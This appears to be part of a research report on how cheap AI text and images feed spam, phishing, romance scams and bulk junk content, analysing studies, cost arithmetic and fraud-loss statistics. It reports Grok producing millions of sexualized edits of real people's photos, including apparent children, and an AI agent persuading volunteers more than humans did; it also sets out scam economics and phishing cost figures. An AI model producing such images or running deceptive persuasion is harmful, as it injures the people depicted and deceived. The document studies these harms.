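Sometimes even the customer doesn't know which model answered. Anthropic says that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, mostly to Opus, and that DeepSeek did something similar with some users of coding tools. A marketplace could therefore have recorded a call to a cheap DeepSeek model when Opus answered it. This probably has little effect on the traffic figures given earlier. Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges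 to DeepSeek over two weeks in July, or about 860,000 a day, and not all of them came from customers. DeepSeek V4 Flash alone handled 124 million calls on OpenRouter in one day in August.

A developer could estimate the real abuse rate much more accurately by checking a random sample of calls from each tier. If one call in 10,000 were abusive, a sample of a million calls would contain about a hundred abusive ones, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. But reviewers who read single calls would have marked the dating apps' messages as harmless. They would have to sample whole accounts and find out what each one was for. Even that might fail if a criminal spread the work over many accounts or a reseller mixed it with other customers' work.

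## How much spam and bulk content AI now writes

Researchers outside the AI companies can count AI-generated material in inboxes, on music services and on social networks. By April 2025, AI was writing about half of the spam in one large sample, but the available figures show no matching growth in the amount of spam. Bulk AI content has done clearer damage where people have to check each item or where each item is harmful in itself.

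### Half of spam, a seventh of business fraud

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025, which the email security company Barracuda had detected. Barracuda staff worked on the study with researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago.

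Emails aren't labeled as human-written or AI-written, so the researchers used their dates. People almost certainly wrote the emails sent before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the share of those emails that a detector flags as AI-written shows how often it gives false alarms. The researchers also generated a varied set of emails with language models to measure how much AI text a detector misses. They calibrated three detectors this way and based their estimate on the most precise one.

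The share of emails a detector flags can be corrected for its mistakes. If it flags a share q of all emails, a share f of the human ones and a share t of the AI ones, the true AI share is (q − f) / (t − f). In an invented example, a detector flags 51% of all emails and 1% of human ones. The true AI share is about 50.5% if it catches every AI email, but about 63% if it catches only 80% of them. A detector that rarely flags human text but misses some AI text therefore tends to underestimate the AI share.

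In April 2025, AI wrote an estimated 51% or more of spam and 14% or more of business email compromise messages, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier and asks an employee to send money. Spam goes to far more people than this fraud, which targets a few chosen carefully. AI use was higher for spam, where each message is worth less to the sender, as the volume argument would predict.

According to the technology news site DIGIT, AI's share of spam grew steadily until early 2024, jumped in March of that year and then fluctuated from July. A few large senders changing their methods could produce this pattern, though the study doesn't identify any.

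The false-alarm rate comes from 2022, and human writing has changed since then. An email may also look AI-written when a person drafted the scam and a model only corrected the English. The sample contains only emails that Barracuda caught, so if AI helps spam get past filters, AI's share of the spam that people see could be higher than 51%. The estimate is also now twenty months old.

AI changed the wording of these emails more than the tricks in them. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes the AI-written emails as more formal, more sophisticated and less prone to grammatical errors than the human ones, but not significantly more urgent, although scammers commonly use urgency to rush victims. Wei Hao, the lead author, told Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, that attackers were mainly improving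 quality, not changing strategy.

Attackers also appeared to use AI to reword one message many times, perhaps to learn which versions got past filters and drew more clicks. The emails contain no record of how many people clicked.

They also can't show which model wrote the emails. Rewording a short email is easy for a small model, and the AkiraBot spammer used GPT-4o mini for much the same job. But an open-weight model on a private computer, or a frontier model in a chat window, could have written any of these emails. The 51% covers all AI models, and nobody knows how much of it came from the small tier.

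### Why a larger share need not mean more spam

Suppose spammers sent 100 emails in 2022, all written by people. If AI now writes 51% of spam, they might still send 100 emails, 51 of them written by a model, or they might send the original 100 plus another 104 written by a model. The AI share is the same in both cases, but the amount of spam has grown only in the second, where it has roughly doubled.

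Figures for total volume are closer to the first case. The security company Kaspersky (2026) found that 44.99% of the world's email traffic in 2025 was spam, down from 48.63% in 2022, nearly all of which was before ChatGPT. The number of spam emails per legitimate email therefore fell by about 14%. The total number of spam emails could still have risen if people sent more email overall, and Kaspersky sees only part of the world's mail. Malicious and unwanted attachments rose 15% in 2025, to more than 144 million.

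Phishing, which uses deceptive messages and fake websites to steal passwords or financial details, was also flat until recently. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, counted 3.76 million attacks in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025 (*Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025*). The 2026 numbers are higher, with 971,181 attacks in the first quarter and 1,069,681 in the second (*Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026*). June had 425,808, the most in any month since April 2023. But April 2023 had 597,789, when ChatGPT was less than five months old.

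These counts are a poor guide to the number of phishing emails because APWG counts each phishing website as one attack, however many messages advertise it. Its separate count of email campaigns fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in early 2026, then rose to 83,951. Changes in reporting may explain some of this variation, because mail systems sometimes stop people from forwarding suspicious emails to APWG.

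Other kinds of fraud grew faster in the same quarter. One APWG member saw phishing by text message rise 40%. Another saw an 88% rise in business email attacks that asked for a wire transfer, and attributed much of it to a single gang, Scripted Sparrow. If one gang can raise the total that much, an increase isn't evidence about AI unless we know how the gang works.

AI-written emails also far outnumber the calls needed to write them. Industry estimates put world email traffic at around 375 billion messages a day in 2025. If 45% of those were spam and AI wrote half of the spam, that would be about 85 billion AI-written emails a day, more than 130 times the calls OpenRouter handled on the August day. Writing each one separately at the small-tier price given earlier, $130 per million emails, would cost about $11 million a day, or $4 billion a year.

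Spammers almost certainly don't earn enough to pay that. Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated in *The Economics of Spam* (2012) that spammers and the merchants they advertise took in about $200 million a year worldwide. Their estimate is old, and running a model privately can be cheaper than paying list prices, but the cost is twenty times the revenue. Most AI-written spam must therefore be text that a model wrote once and a spammer sent to many people. Since a few calls can produce a lot of spam, a developer that looks only for accounts with enormous traffic could miss the source.

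### Where "more than 80%" comes from

News reports in 2026 gave a much higher number for AI's share of email scams. Catalan News' *More than 80% of email scams now use AI* (2026) cites the Catalan Cybersecurity Agency's outlook report for 2026, which reported that 82.6% of emails with malicious links contained AI-generated content. Digital Watch's *AI-driven scams dominate malicious email campaigns* repeated the figure.

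The number probably came from KnowBe4, a company that sells email security and staff training. Its *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025), published in March, puts the share of phishing emails that used AI between September 2024 and February 2025 at 82.6%. A research survey, *SoK* (2025), repeats the figure and credits KnowBe4. The link to the Catalan agency is inferred from the matching decimal, but an unrelated match would be a remarkable coincidence.

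If the inference is right, the claim became stronger as people repeated it. KnowBe4's figure covers all phishing emails, and only 54.9% of those contained a phishing link. For its 2024 figure of 73.8%, KnowBe4 said the emails "exhibited some use of AI", which could mean much less than AI writing the message. When the number appeared in Barcelona, the period it covered had ended almost a year earlier.

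KnowBe4 doesn't explain how it detected the use of AI. Its report closely links AI with "polymorphic" campaigns, in which each email differs slightly from the next. The subject lines in its examples end in strings of random characters, which any programmer could produce with a few lines of ordinary code.

The report's figures for polymorphic emails are also hard to reconcile. According to the text, 76.4% of phishing attacks in 2024 had at least one polymorphic feature, yet no month in the report's chart for that year is above 74.3%. A year later, KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2026) gave 56.9% for 2024, which matches the average of the monthly figures. The higher figure may be a share of campaigns and the lower one a share of emails, but neither report explains the difference.

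The 2026 report calls 85.8% of recent phishing attacks "AI driven", again without stating how it detected them. Phishing is a different category from spam and business email compromise, so these figures don't directly contradict Hao and colleagues' 51% and 14%. But Hao and colleagues' figures deserve far more weight because they tested their detectors on emails whose authorship they knew.

### Items that cost more to check than to make

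Spam does much of its harm to people who never fall for it. Rao and Reiley estimated that it cost American firms and consumers nearly $20 billion a year, mostly in wasted time and filtering. That was about a hundred times what the senders and their merchants earned. Spam filters keep that cost down by checking messages automatically. When people have to do the checking, it can take far fewer items to cause trouble.

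The best-known case is curl, an open-source program that transfers data over the internet and runs inside billions of devices. In 2019 the curl project began paying rewards to people who found security flaws in the software. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, ended the rewards in January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, he reported that the reward program had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000, but that the share of reports that were real had fallen from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025.

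In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that the project was receiving about two security reports a week. He estimated that about a fifth of that year's reports were "AI slop", meaning plausible text about flaws that didn't exist. Three or four people checked each report, each spending between half an hour and a few hours on it. If three people spend an hour each, finding one real vulnerability takes about 20 person-hours when 15% of reports are genuine and 60 when 5% are.

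No developer would notice two reports a week in its traffic. Nobody knows which models wrote them, and the price hardly matters. A 1,000-token report costs a twentieth of a cent to generate on the small tier and four cents on the frontier tier, while the possible reward was thousands of dollars, so this kind of overload doesn't require cheap models. The slop estimate also doesn't account for most of the bad reports, so people chasing rewards without AI may have caused some of the decline in quality.

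Better models changed the problem within months. In April 2026 Stenberg wrote that the slop had largely given way to a flood of security reports, many of them really good, which took hours a day to handle. The maintainers were still overloaded, but the work was now worthwhile. Counting the hours spent on AI-written reports would miss this difference between the two periods, even though each additional report in the second may well have done more good than harm.

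Music services receive much more AI-generated content and have a cheaper way to deal with it. Deezer, a French streaming company, built a detector for songs made entirely by AI and has published counts of them since January 2025.

| | January 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made songs uploaded per day | 10,000 | about 75,000 |
| Share of all uploads | 10% | 44% |
| Implied uploads not made by AI | about 90,000 | about 95,000 |

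The last row follows from the other two and shows a clear difference from spam. Uploads of human-made music stayed about the same, and AI songs raised the total by about 70%.

People rarely listen to AI songs on Deezer. In April 2026 these songs accounted for 1% to 3% of streams, and the company judged 85% of those streams fraudulent, typically from bots that play songs to collect royalties. Genuine streams of AI songs therefore made up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Deezer withholds payment for the fraudulent streams and keeps AI songs out of its recommendations. It also licenses its detector to others, which gives it a reason to publicize the volume of AI songs.

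The generators behind the songs are cheap. Deezer names Suno and Udio as the main ones it detects, and Suno's $10 monthly plan allows about 500 songs, or two cents each. At that price, a day's 75,000 AI uploads would cost about $1,500 to make. But these are specialized music models whose makers don't publish their sizes, so this case supports the argument about cheap AI in general more than the one about small language models.

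Scientific publishing is more like curl, because judging a paper takes an expert. In October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Its moderators were receiving hundreds of review articles a month and described most of them as little more than annotated bibliographies. They blamed language models for making such papers fast and easy to write, but did not say how many were AI-written.

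In *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (2025), Suchak and colleagues counted papers that each used a large public database of Americans' health to report a link between one factor and one disease. An average of four a year came out from 2014 to 2021, compared with 190 in about the first ten months of 2024. The researchers suspected AI-assisted writing and paper mills, which are businesses that sell authorship, but they couldn't separate the two. The publishers PLOS and Frontiers have since tightened their rules for papers based on open health data.

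Rules like these shift the burden to honest authors. A researcher with a good review article now can't post it on arXiv until a journal accepts it, and a skilled bug hunter no longer gets paid for finding a flaw in curl. These losses are part of aggregate harm too, although they come from the response to AI text and a count of abusive model calls would miss them.

### Sexualized images made with Grok

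In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photos of real people, often women who had posted pictures of themselves. Users typically asked Grok to remove clothing or replace it with a bikini, and Grok posted the results publicly in reply. A single image like this can seriously hurt the person in it, unlike a junk song.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in January 2026 that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in the eleven days from December 29 to January 8, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The total averages about 270,000 images a day, more than the 169,000 daily messages in the dating-app scam.

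The group drew a random sample of 20,000 from the about 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X in that period. An AI tool sorted the sample, and staff checked by hand the images it flagged as showing children. The group classed 12,995 images, or 65%, as sexualized and realistic, and 101 as sexualized and realistic images of likely children. Multiplying each count by about 230, the ratio of the full set to the sample, gives the two totals.

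Chance error in the larger estimate is only about 30,000 images either way, but for the estimate of images of children it is about 20%, because that estimate rests on only 101 images. The group's definition matters more, because it counted people in underwear or swimwear as well as sexual poses. The group also didn't examine the requests, so it couldn't tell how many images showed real people who hadn't consented. X had unsuccessfully sued the group in 2023 over its earlier research, so the two were already opponents.

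In a separate, more cautious estimate, The New York Times found that Grok had posted about 4.4 million images over nine days and that at least 1.8 million of them (41%) were sexualized images of women. The two estimates differ by more than a million images, but by either one, the abuse was on a larger scale than any AI company has reported for text.

On January 9, X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers. Five days later, it announced that no user, including subscribers, could use Grok on X to edit real people into revealing clothing, and that it would block such images where they are illegal. Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person hadn't consented. Grok still produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month.

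xAI, the company that makes Grok, hasn't published the size of the image model or what an image costs to produce. Users paid nothing until January 9, so the images were cheap for the people who wanted them. Price alone can't explain the outbreak, since other companies offered free image generators too. Grok accepted requests that most of them refused, and it posted the results where other users could see them and copy the idea.

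The earlier hypothetical example assumed that one small-tier call in 100,000 is harmful. About half of Grok's image replies were sexualized, although not every such image harmed a real person. A developer's choice of what to refuse can evidently change the abuse rate by a factor of thousands, far more than the eighty-fold price difference between the small and frontier tiers.

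## Whether cheap text makes scams pay

To make money, a scammer has to reach people, persuade some of them, answer those who respond and collect the payment. A language model can help with persuading and answering, but it helps much less with reaching people and collecting payment, which have often determined whether a scam earns anything.

### The break-even condition

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, give the basic rule for bulk email. A campaign is profitable as long as the share of messages that end in a sale, multiplied by the profit on a sale, exceeds the cost of delivering one message. Many scams also have to deal with people who respond but never pay. With that cost included, the condition is:

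r × (c × V − h) > d + w

The left side is the yield per message, where r is the share of messages that get a response, c is the share of responders who pay, V is the amount the scammer keeps from each payer, and h is the cost of dealing with one response. The right side is the cost per message, where d is the cost of delivery and w is the cost of writing.

Cheap text lowers w. A model that can hold a conversation also lowers h, and a persuasive one may raise r, c or V. No model makes delivery cheaper. Skeptics who say text was never scarce are claiming that w was already close to zero, which was true for bulk spam in 2008.

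Kanich and colleagues measured the other terms by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They changed the links in some of the emails so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site. Over 26 days they tracked 347.6 million emails for an online pharmacy. These brought 10,522 visitors, 28 of whom tried to buy products worth a total of $2,731.88.

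That is one sale per 12.4 million emails, or $7.86 in revenue per million. Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 to deliver a million emails, about ten times that revenue. The researchers suspected that Storm's owners were selling the drugs themselves, since anyone who had to pay for delivery would have lost money.

Having a model write every email afresh would have cost about 17 times what the campaign earned at the small-tier price of $130 per million short emails, and about 1,300 times at the frontier price. Even with free delivery, the small-tier model's wording would have had to raise sales seventeenfold to pay for itself. Storm's software already varied each message by filling templates with different words and subject lines, at almost no cost.

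The request in the email affected the response rate more than better prose could be expected to. Two other Storm campaigns offered a free electronic postcard that was malware. Per email, people ran the fake postcard 47 to 69 times as often as they tried to buy from the pharmacy.

### Delivery and payment

Most of the pharmacy emails never reached an inbox, so they couldn't persuade anyone. Receiving mail servers accepted only about 24% of them. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail delivered fewer than one in 14,000 to the inbox, and Hotmail delivered none.

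When a filter is that strict, AI rewording could in principle raise a spammer's sales many times over by getting more emails through. But many filters judge the sender as well as the text. About 81% of the Storm computers that reported on their deliveries appeared on a widely used blocklist of spamming addresses, most of them before the researchers saw them receive instructions. Rewording an email doesn't help if the receiving server refuses everything from the sender's address.

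Spammers had even fewer alternatives for processing payments. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion spam links between August and October 2010 and made more than 100 purchases to find out who handled each stage of the business. Three banks processed the payments for over 95% of the drugs, replica goods and software that the spam advertised. A spammer could easily replace a web host and buy domain names in bulk for under a dollar each. But opening an account with a new bank meant fees, background checks and days of delay, and few banks would knowingly accept such customers.

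Both studies are old, and Kanich and colleagues caution strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns. The spammers they studied sold products by credit card, but romance and investment scammers now often take cryptocurrency, so pressure on a few banks wouldn't stop them. They still have to launder the money, and cheaper text doesn't reduce that cost.

### Why scammers send unbelievable emails

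Scams that involve conversation require somebody to answer the replies, which pharmacy spam mostly does not. This work helps explain why emails about lost West African fortunes are so absurd, even though a more believable story would surely fool more people.

Herley argued in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012) that a ridiculous story saves the scammer money. It puts off doubters at the start, so the scammer wastes less work on people who will back out before paying, and those who do reply are unusually likely to pay. Popular Science's *Those Nigerian Scam Emails Spin an Outrageous Yarn for a Reason* (2012) quotes Herley's view that a less outlandish email would draw more replies, including more from promising victims, but would earn less overall.

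In the break-even condition, the absurd story lowers r and raises c, which benefits the scammer only if h is large. The next table shows this with invented numbers for a million emails that cost $80 to deliver, where each person who pays loses $1,000. The model costs are for 94 calls of the typical size, matching the average number of messages per person in the dating-app case.

| | Absurd story | Believable story |
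|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 1,000 |
| People who pay | 5 | 10 |
| Profit if people answer, at $20 per reply | $2,920 | −$10,080 |
| Profit if a small-tier model answers, at 2 cents | $4,918 | $9,900 |
| Profit if a frontier model answers, at $1.63 | $4,757 | $8,290 |

When people answer the replies, only the absurd story makes money. When either model answers, the believable story earns about twice as much as the absurd one. Switching to the believable story means the scam takes money from ten people instead of five and wastes the time of 990 others instead of 95. This change happens because the model makes it worthwhile to answer doubters, and writing costs play no part in it.

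The example assumes that a model persuades people as well as a human scammer does, which the experiments below partly test. The scam would also be profitable with the frontier model instead of the small one. The frontier model costs eighty times as much per conversation but still leaves the scammer with 84% of the profit.

Herley also found that when potential victims become ten times rarer, the number a scammer can profitably find may fall a thousandfold, because only the most promising fraction of them are worth pursuing. Cheaper conversation should have the opposite effect, and could make some scams profitable that once had too few potential victims.

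*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), which used Reddit data to study scams sent to people's phones, loosely supports this. Scams that ask for a reply rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT became widely available. But cheap, ready-made phishing kits spread in the same period, and the researchers couldn't tell which messages a model had written.

### A phishing test on university staff

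*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, provides the most useful measurement of what AI adds to a scam email. The researchers ran a simulated attack on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its security training.

The researchers found public information on the web about 4,010 of the employees. Of these, 3,310 received an email that AI had tailored to them, and 100 received one that a senior researcher had tailored by hand. The remaining 600, and the 3,731 employees for whom the researchers found no public information, received one of two generic emails. One was an invitation, written by GPT-4o, to a survey about communication at the university, and the other was a standard password-reset message from earlier training.

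Open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters did the research for the personalized AI emails and wrote them, all on a single graphics card. The researchers had trained the model that wrote the emails on fictitious examples from GPT-4o, a larger model.

| Type of email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Human, personalized | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
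| AI, generic | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Human, generic | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The first rate is a share of the emails sent, and the other three are shares of the emails delivered. The rate for AI-personalized emails is 10.4% of those delivered.

Using AI to write generic emails made no measurable difference to the click rate, but personalization roughly doubled it. Among employees with public information available about them, 10.0% of the AI-personalized emails sent were clicked, compared with 6.0% of the generic AI emails and 4.7% of the generic human ones. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalization almost tripled the click rate, which overstates the effect because most people who received a generic email had no public information available about them, and such people clicked less often. Some of the doubling may also come from the subject matter, because each generic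 group received a single message, and the password-reset email resembled ones that staff had already seen in training.

The fairer comparison also gives a rough value for the marginal share in the harm formula. If the alternative to a personalized AI email is a generic one, a little under half of the clicks were marginal. If the alternative is one tailored by a skilled person, the AI reduced the number of clicks, but nobody could tailor thousands of emails by hand as fast as the AI can.

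Producing 4,010 personalized emails cost about $120, or about 3 cents each, and most of that went to renting the graphics card. At a 10% click rate, that is about 30 cents per click. The human author spent seven minutes on each email and got 24 clicks from 100 emails, which is about 29 minutes of skilled labor per click, or nearly $10 at $20 an hour. To match the AI's cost per click, the human would have to work for about 62 cents an hour.

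Three cents can still be too much to pay for personalizing an email. Personalized emails got roughly one more click per 21 sent than generic emails to the same kind of employee, at a cost of about 64 cents per extra click. At the 2008 delivery price, three cents would deliver about 375 generic emails, so a spammer with plenty of addresses may do better by sending more of those. Someone trying to break into one particular organization has too few targets to do that.

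The experiment measured clicks, not losses. The linked page explained that the email was a test, so the experiment couldn't show how many people would have typed in a password. On Storm's pharmacy site, only one visitor in 376 tried to buy anything. The university had also warned staff a week before the emails began, which probably lowered the click rates.

Delivery was much easier than it would be for a real attacker, because the university exempted the sending server from its spam filter. When the researchers tested the filter on 3,949 of their emails, it flagged only one, so it would rarely have caught the attack from the wording alone. But the emails came from a small set of invented senders, and the university could have blocked those names once it noticed them. A campaign against many organizations would give defenders more chances to notice such patterns. The results also come from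 a single university, where emails from strangers about conferences or research projects are not unusual.

### A week of messages from a stranger

A model can replace much more labor in a romance scam, which takes weeks of conversation, than in an email, which takes a few minutes to write. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations, most of them trafficking survivors. They then compared an AI with human conversation partners.

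In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% of the workers found targets and built trust with them, largely by following scripts. Senior staff took over when it was time to get the money. In 34 interviews from late 2024 onward, every person said they had used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers routinely used it to translate, polish their language and draft replies. The researchers heard of no scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labor was still cheaper than API calls.

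That may no longer be true of small models. At the 60 messages an hour assumed earlier, a worker sends 720 messages in a twelve-hour shift. Generating that many with calls of typical size would cost about 16 cents on the small tier and about $12.50 on the frontier tier. Long conversations would cost several times more. Even so, the small tier probably costs less than a worker's food and housing, while the frontier tier may cost more. The price difference between tiers could therefore determine whether a gang automates this kind of scam.

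Scam gangs have expenses besides text. They often pay $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind a fake profile, which is thousands of times what a 94-message conversation costs with a small-tier model. They also need programmers, and accounts that AI companies don't ban.

The experiment simulated the trust-building stage. Twenty-two volunteers, mostly recruited through a university, each exchanged WhatsApp messages with two strangers for a week. They believed both were people, but one was an AI agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled the agent's conversations, and GPT-4o did supporting tasks such as summarizing earlier messages. On the seventh day, each stranger tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

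The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also gave the AI higher scores on trust questionnaires (p = 0.007, meaning a difference this large would be unlikely if they trusted both partners equally) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One volunteer called the AI "almost addictive" company.

The trust result is stronger than the compliance result. Gressel and colleagues don't give a p-value for compliance. A standard test gives a value between about 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many volunteers said yes to both partners, so the result could be due to chance. The requests also differed, with the human partners recommending a puzzle app and the AI recommending a productivity app.

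The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, and scammers with months of practice might well have done better. The study also asked volunteers to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, which removed the early stage when many real targets stop replying. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

The study is therefore stronger evidence that a model can build relationships with people than that it does so better than experienced scammers. The dating-app operation also supports the first claim, since people paid to keep talking to Claude's personas.

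Neither case shows how well a small model would perform. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a middle-tier model, and Anthropic didn't name the model in the dating app case. Small models have since caught up with the middle-tier models of that period on some tests, so they may be good enough at friendly conversation too.

Gressel and colleagues also tested content filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google on 250 romance-scam conversations they had generated with AI. None of the filters correctly identified any of them. Meta's filter caught 98% of a comparable set of fake tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands. The romance conversations covered only the friendly early stages, so the filters had little to detect.

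### Whether better models would earn more

Scammers would have a reason to move from small models to frontier models if the extra money they brought in exceeded the extra cost. Whether it did would depend on how much each target is worth.

In the university test, the human author's emails had a click rate of 24.2%, compared with 10.0% for the small models' emails, which suggests that the models' emails could be improved. The group that received the human author's emails was small, so the true rate for those emails could be anywhere from about 17% to 33%. The author also had only seven minutes per email and might have done better with more time.

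The small models also made poor use of detailed information. Employees with the most public information clicked on 6.3% of the AI-personalized emails, compared with more than 12% for everyone else. Czybik and colleagues think the models turned long profiles into vaguer emails. Employees with a large public presence may instead be more cautious, although their responses to the generic emails didn't clearly show this. In a small informal trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models did.

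The system in the university test read up to about 20,000 tokens of web pages per person. Doing this through an API at current prices, without reasoning tokens, would cost up to about 28 cents per email on the frontier tier and a third of a cent on the small tier. If the frontier model matched the human's click rate and the small model stayed at 10.0%, each additional click would cost roughly $1.90, so the upgrade would pay only if an additional click earned the scammer more than that on average.

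A visitor to Storm's pharmacy was worth about 26 cents, so a business like that would stay with the small model or a plain template. If one click in a thousand led to a $10,000 theft, each click would be worth $10 on average, and the frontier model would easily pay for itself.

The cost is much lower when the model has less to read. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared five models at writing emails based on public social media data. GPT-4 had the highest success rate and cost less than a cent per message even at its most expensive setting, with prices similar to those of today's frontier models.

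Price matters even less for anything a scammer makes once and reuses, such as a generic email or a fake login page. *PhishGen* (2026) tested how well 14 models could build phishing websites. About 39% of the AI-built sites worked, compared with 58% of 64 real phishing kits. Three models beat the kits, led by GPT-4.1 at 90%, but GPT-5, a newer model from the same company, produced a working site only 34% of the time. The newest model therefore isn't always the best choice for a scammer, who could often use an existing kit instead.

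In scams that depend on long conversations, a frontier model needs to improve results only slightly to justify its higher price. In the invented example above, it costs $1.61 more per conversation. If each victim pays $1,000, the model covers that extra cost by raising the share of responders who pay from 1% to just under 1.2%. Many workers in the scam compounds also used ordinary ChatGPT accounts and didn't pay by the token.

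Price is therefore most likely to keep scammers on small models when each target is worth only a few cents. Scammers who take the most from each victim can best afford frontier models, and for them a model's refusals and the risk of losing an account matter more than price. A gang could also use a small model to build trust and a frontier model or a person to take the money, much as scam compounds now split these jobs between junior and senior staff. The victims' losses would then depend mainly on a few calls to the better model, or on the person.

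## Losses from mass fraud compared with rare severe attacks

Fraud is the easiest of the harms compared here to measure in dollars, because many victims report what they lost. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists $20.9 billion in reported losses from internet crime in 2025, including $17.7 billion from fraud. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports with losses of $15.9 billion that year. Its database also includes reports from other government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, so adding the two totals could count some losses twice.

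### Losses since 2020

British figures come from banks and card companies, through UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026).

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | UK payment fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | £1.20 billion |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | £1.31 billion |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | £1.21 billion |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | £1.17 billion |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | £1.23 billion |
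| 2025 | $20.9 billion | £1.28 billion |

Between 2021 and 2025, American fraud losses tripled while British losses fell by 3%. Criminals could use the same AI models against both countries, so something other than AI probably explains most of the difference. British banks have to reimburse many victims, which gives them a strong reason to block suspicious payments. The two totals also measure different things. The American total comes from voluntary complaints to the FBI, and more than half of it involves cryptocurrency.

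The number of successful frauds in the UK rose by a third between 2020 and 2025, but losses rose by only 6%. The average loss from card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, which UK Finance attributes partly to the one-time passcodes that banks now require. Criminals get around the passcodes by tricking customers into revealing them, but they make less each time. If AI increases the number of successful frauds, total losses need not rise in proportion.

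### What the totals leave out

According to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*, law enforcement believes that only 2% to 6.7% of fraud victims report their losses. The same source says the FTC, after adjusting for underreporting, estimated that fraud cost Americans $196 billion in 2024, about sixteen times the $12.5 billion they reported.

The right adjustment for unreported losses is very uncertain. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024, but the FTC estimated their real losses at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on the method, according to Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*. The multiplier could therefore be anything from 4 to 34. People who lost more than $100,000 accounted for about 68% of the reported losses. If people who lose that much usually report it, multiplying their reported losses by sixteen would greatly exaggerate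 the total.

Changes in reporting can also look like changes in crime. The losses reported to the FBI rose 26% in 2025. If victims had reported 5% of their losses in 2024 and 6.3% in 2025, the total would have risen that much without any additional fraud.

### How much of the fraud AI caused

In 2025 the FBI began marking complaints that refer to AI. It marked 22,364 complaints (2.2% of the total), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total).

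The mark is a poor measure of what AI caused. It applies to any complaint that mentions AI, so it would cover a fake fund that promised profits from "AI trading" even if people wrote every message. It also misses cases in which the victim never suspected that AI was involved, and the FBI thinks there are many of these among investment scams. Only 135 complaints about business email compromise mention AI, and they account for 1% of the losses from that crime, although Hao and colleagues estimated that by April 2025 AI was writing at least 14% of such emails.

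The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, adjusted for under-reporting and put American losses in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. Both numbers are about 7.1 times the FBI's, so the group seems to have scaled up the FBI's total and AI figures by the same factor. Its estimate is therefore probably not independent evidence that AI accounts for a small share of losses.

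The timing of the increase doesn't show how much AI contributed either. Losses reported to the FBI grew by about 57% a year from 2020 to 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT came out, and more slowly, by about 27% a year, from 2022 to 2025. But the pandemic and the cryptocurrency boom may have inflated the earlier growth, so AI could still have contributed a lot to the later growth.

Blaming AI for the entire increase in American fraud losses since 2022 gives a crude high estimate of its share, 51% of losses in 2025. The same method gives 5% for British losses. Neither number is a true upper limit, because fraud might have fallen without AI, and better defenses may have hidden some of AI's effect. These estimates leave shares of 1% and 50% both open to discussion, and the loss statistics don't narrow the range much further.

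According to a statement in UK Finance's press release, AI helped drive a surge in authorised fraud, in which the victim is tricked into making the payment. Losses from authorised fraud rose 19% in 2025. Combined losses from investment, romance, purchase and advance-fee scams rose 35%, and all four reached record highs. Losses from fake invoices and from scammers impersonating bosses, banks or police fell. This pattern partly fits the claim about AI, because a model that can keep up a long conversation should help most with investment and romance scams.

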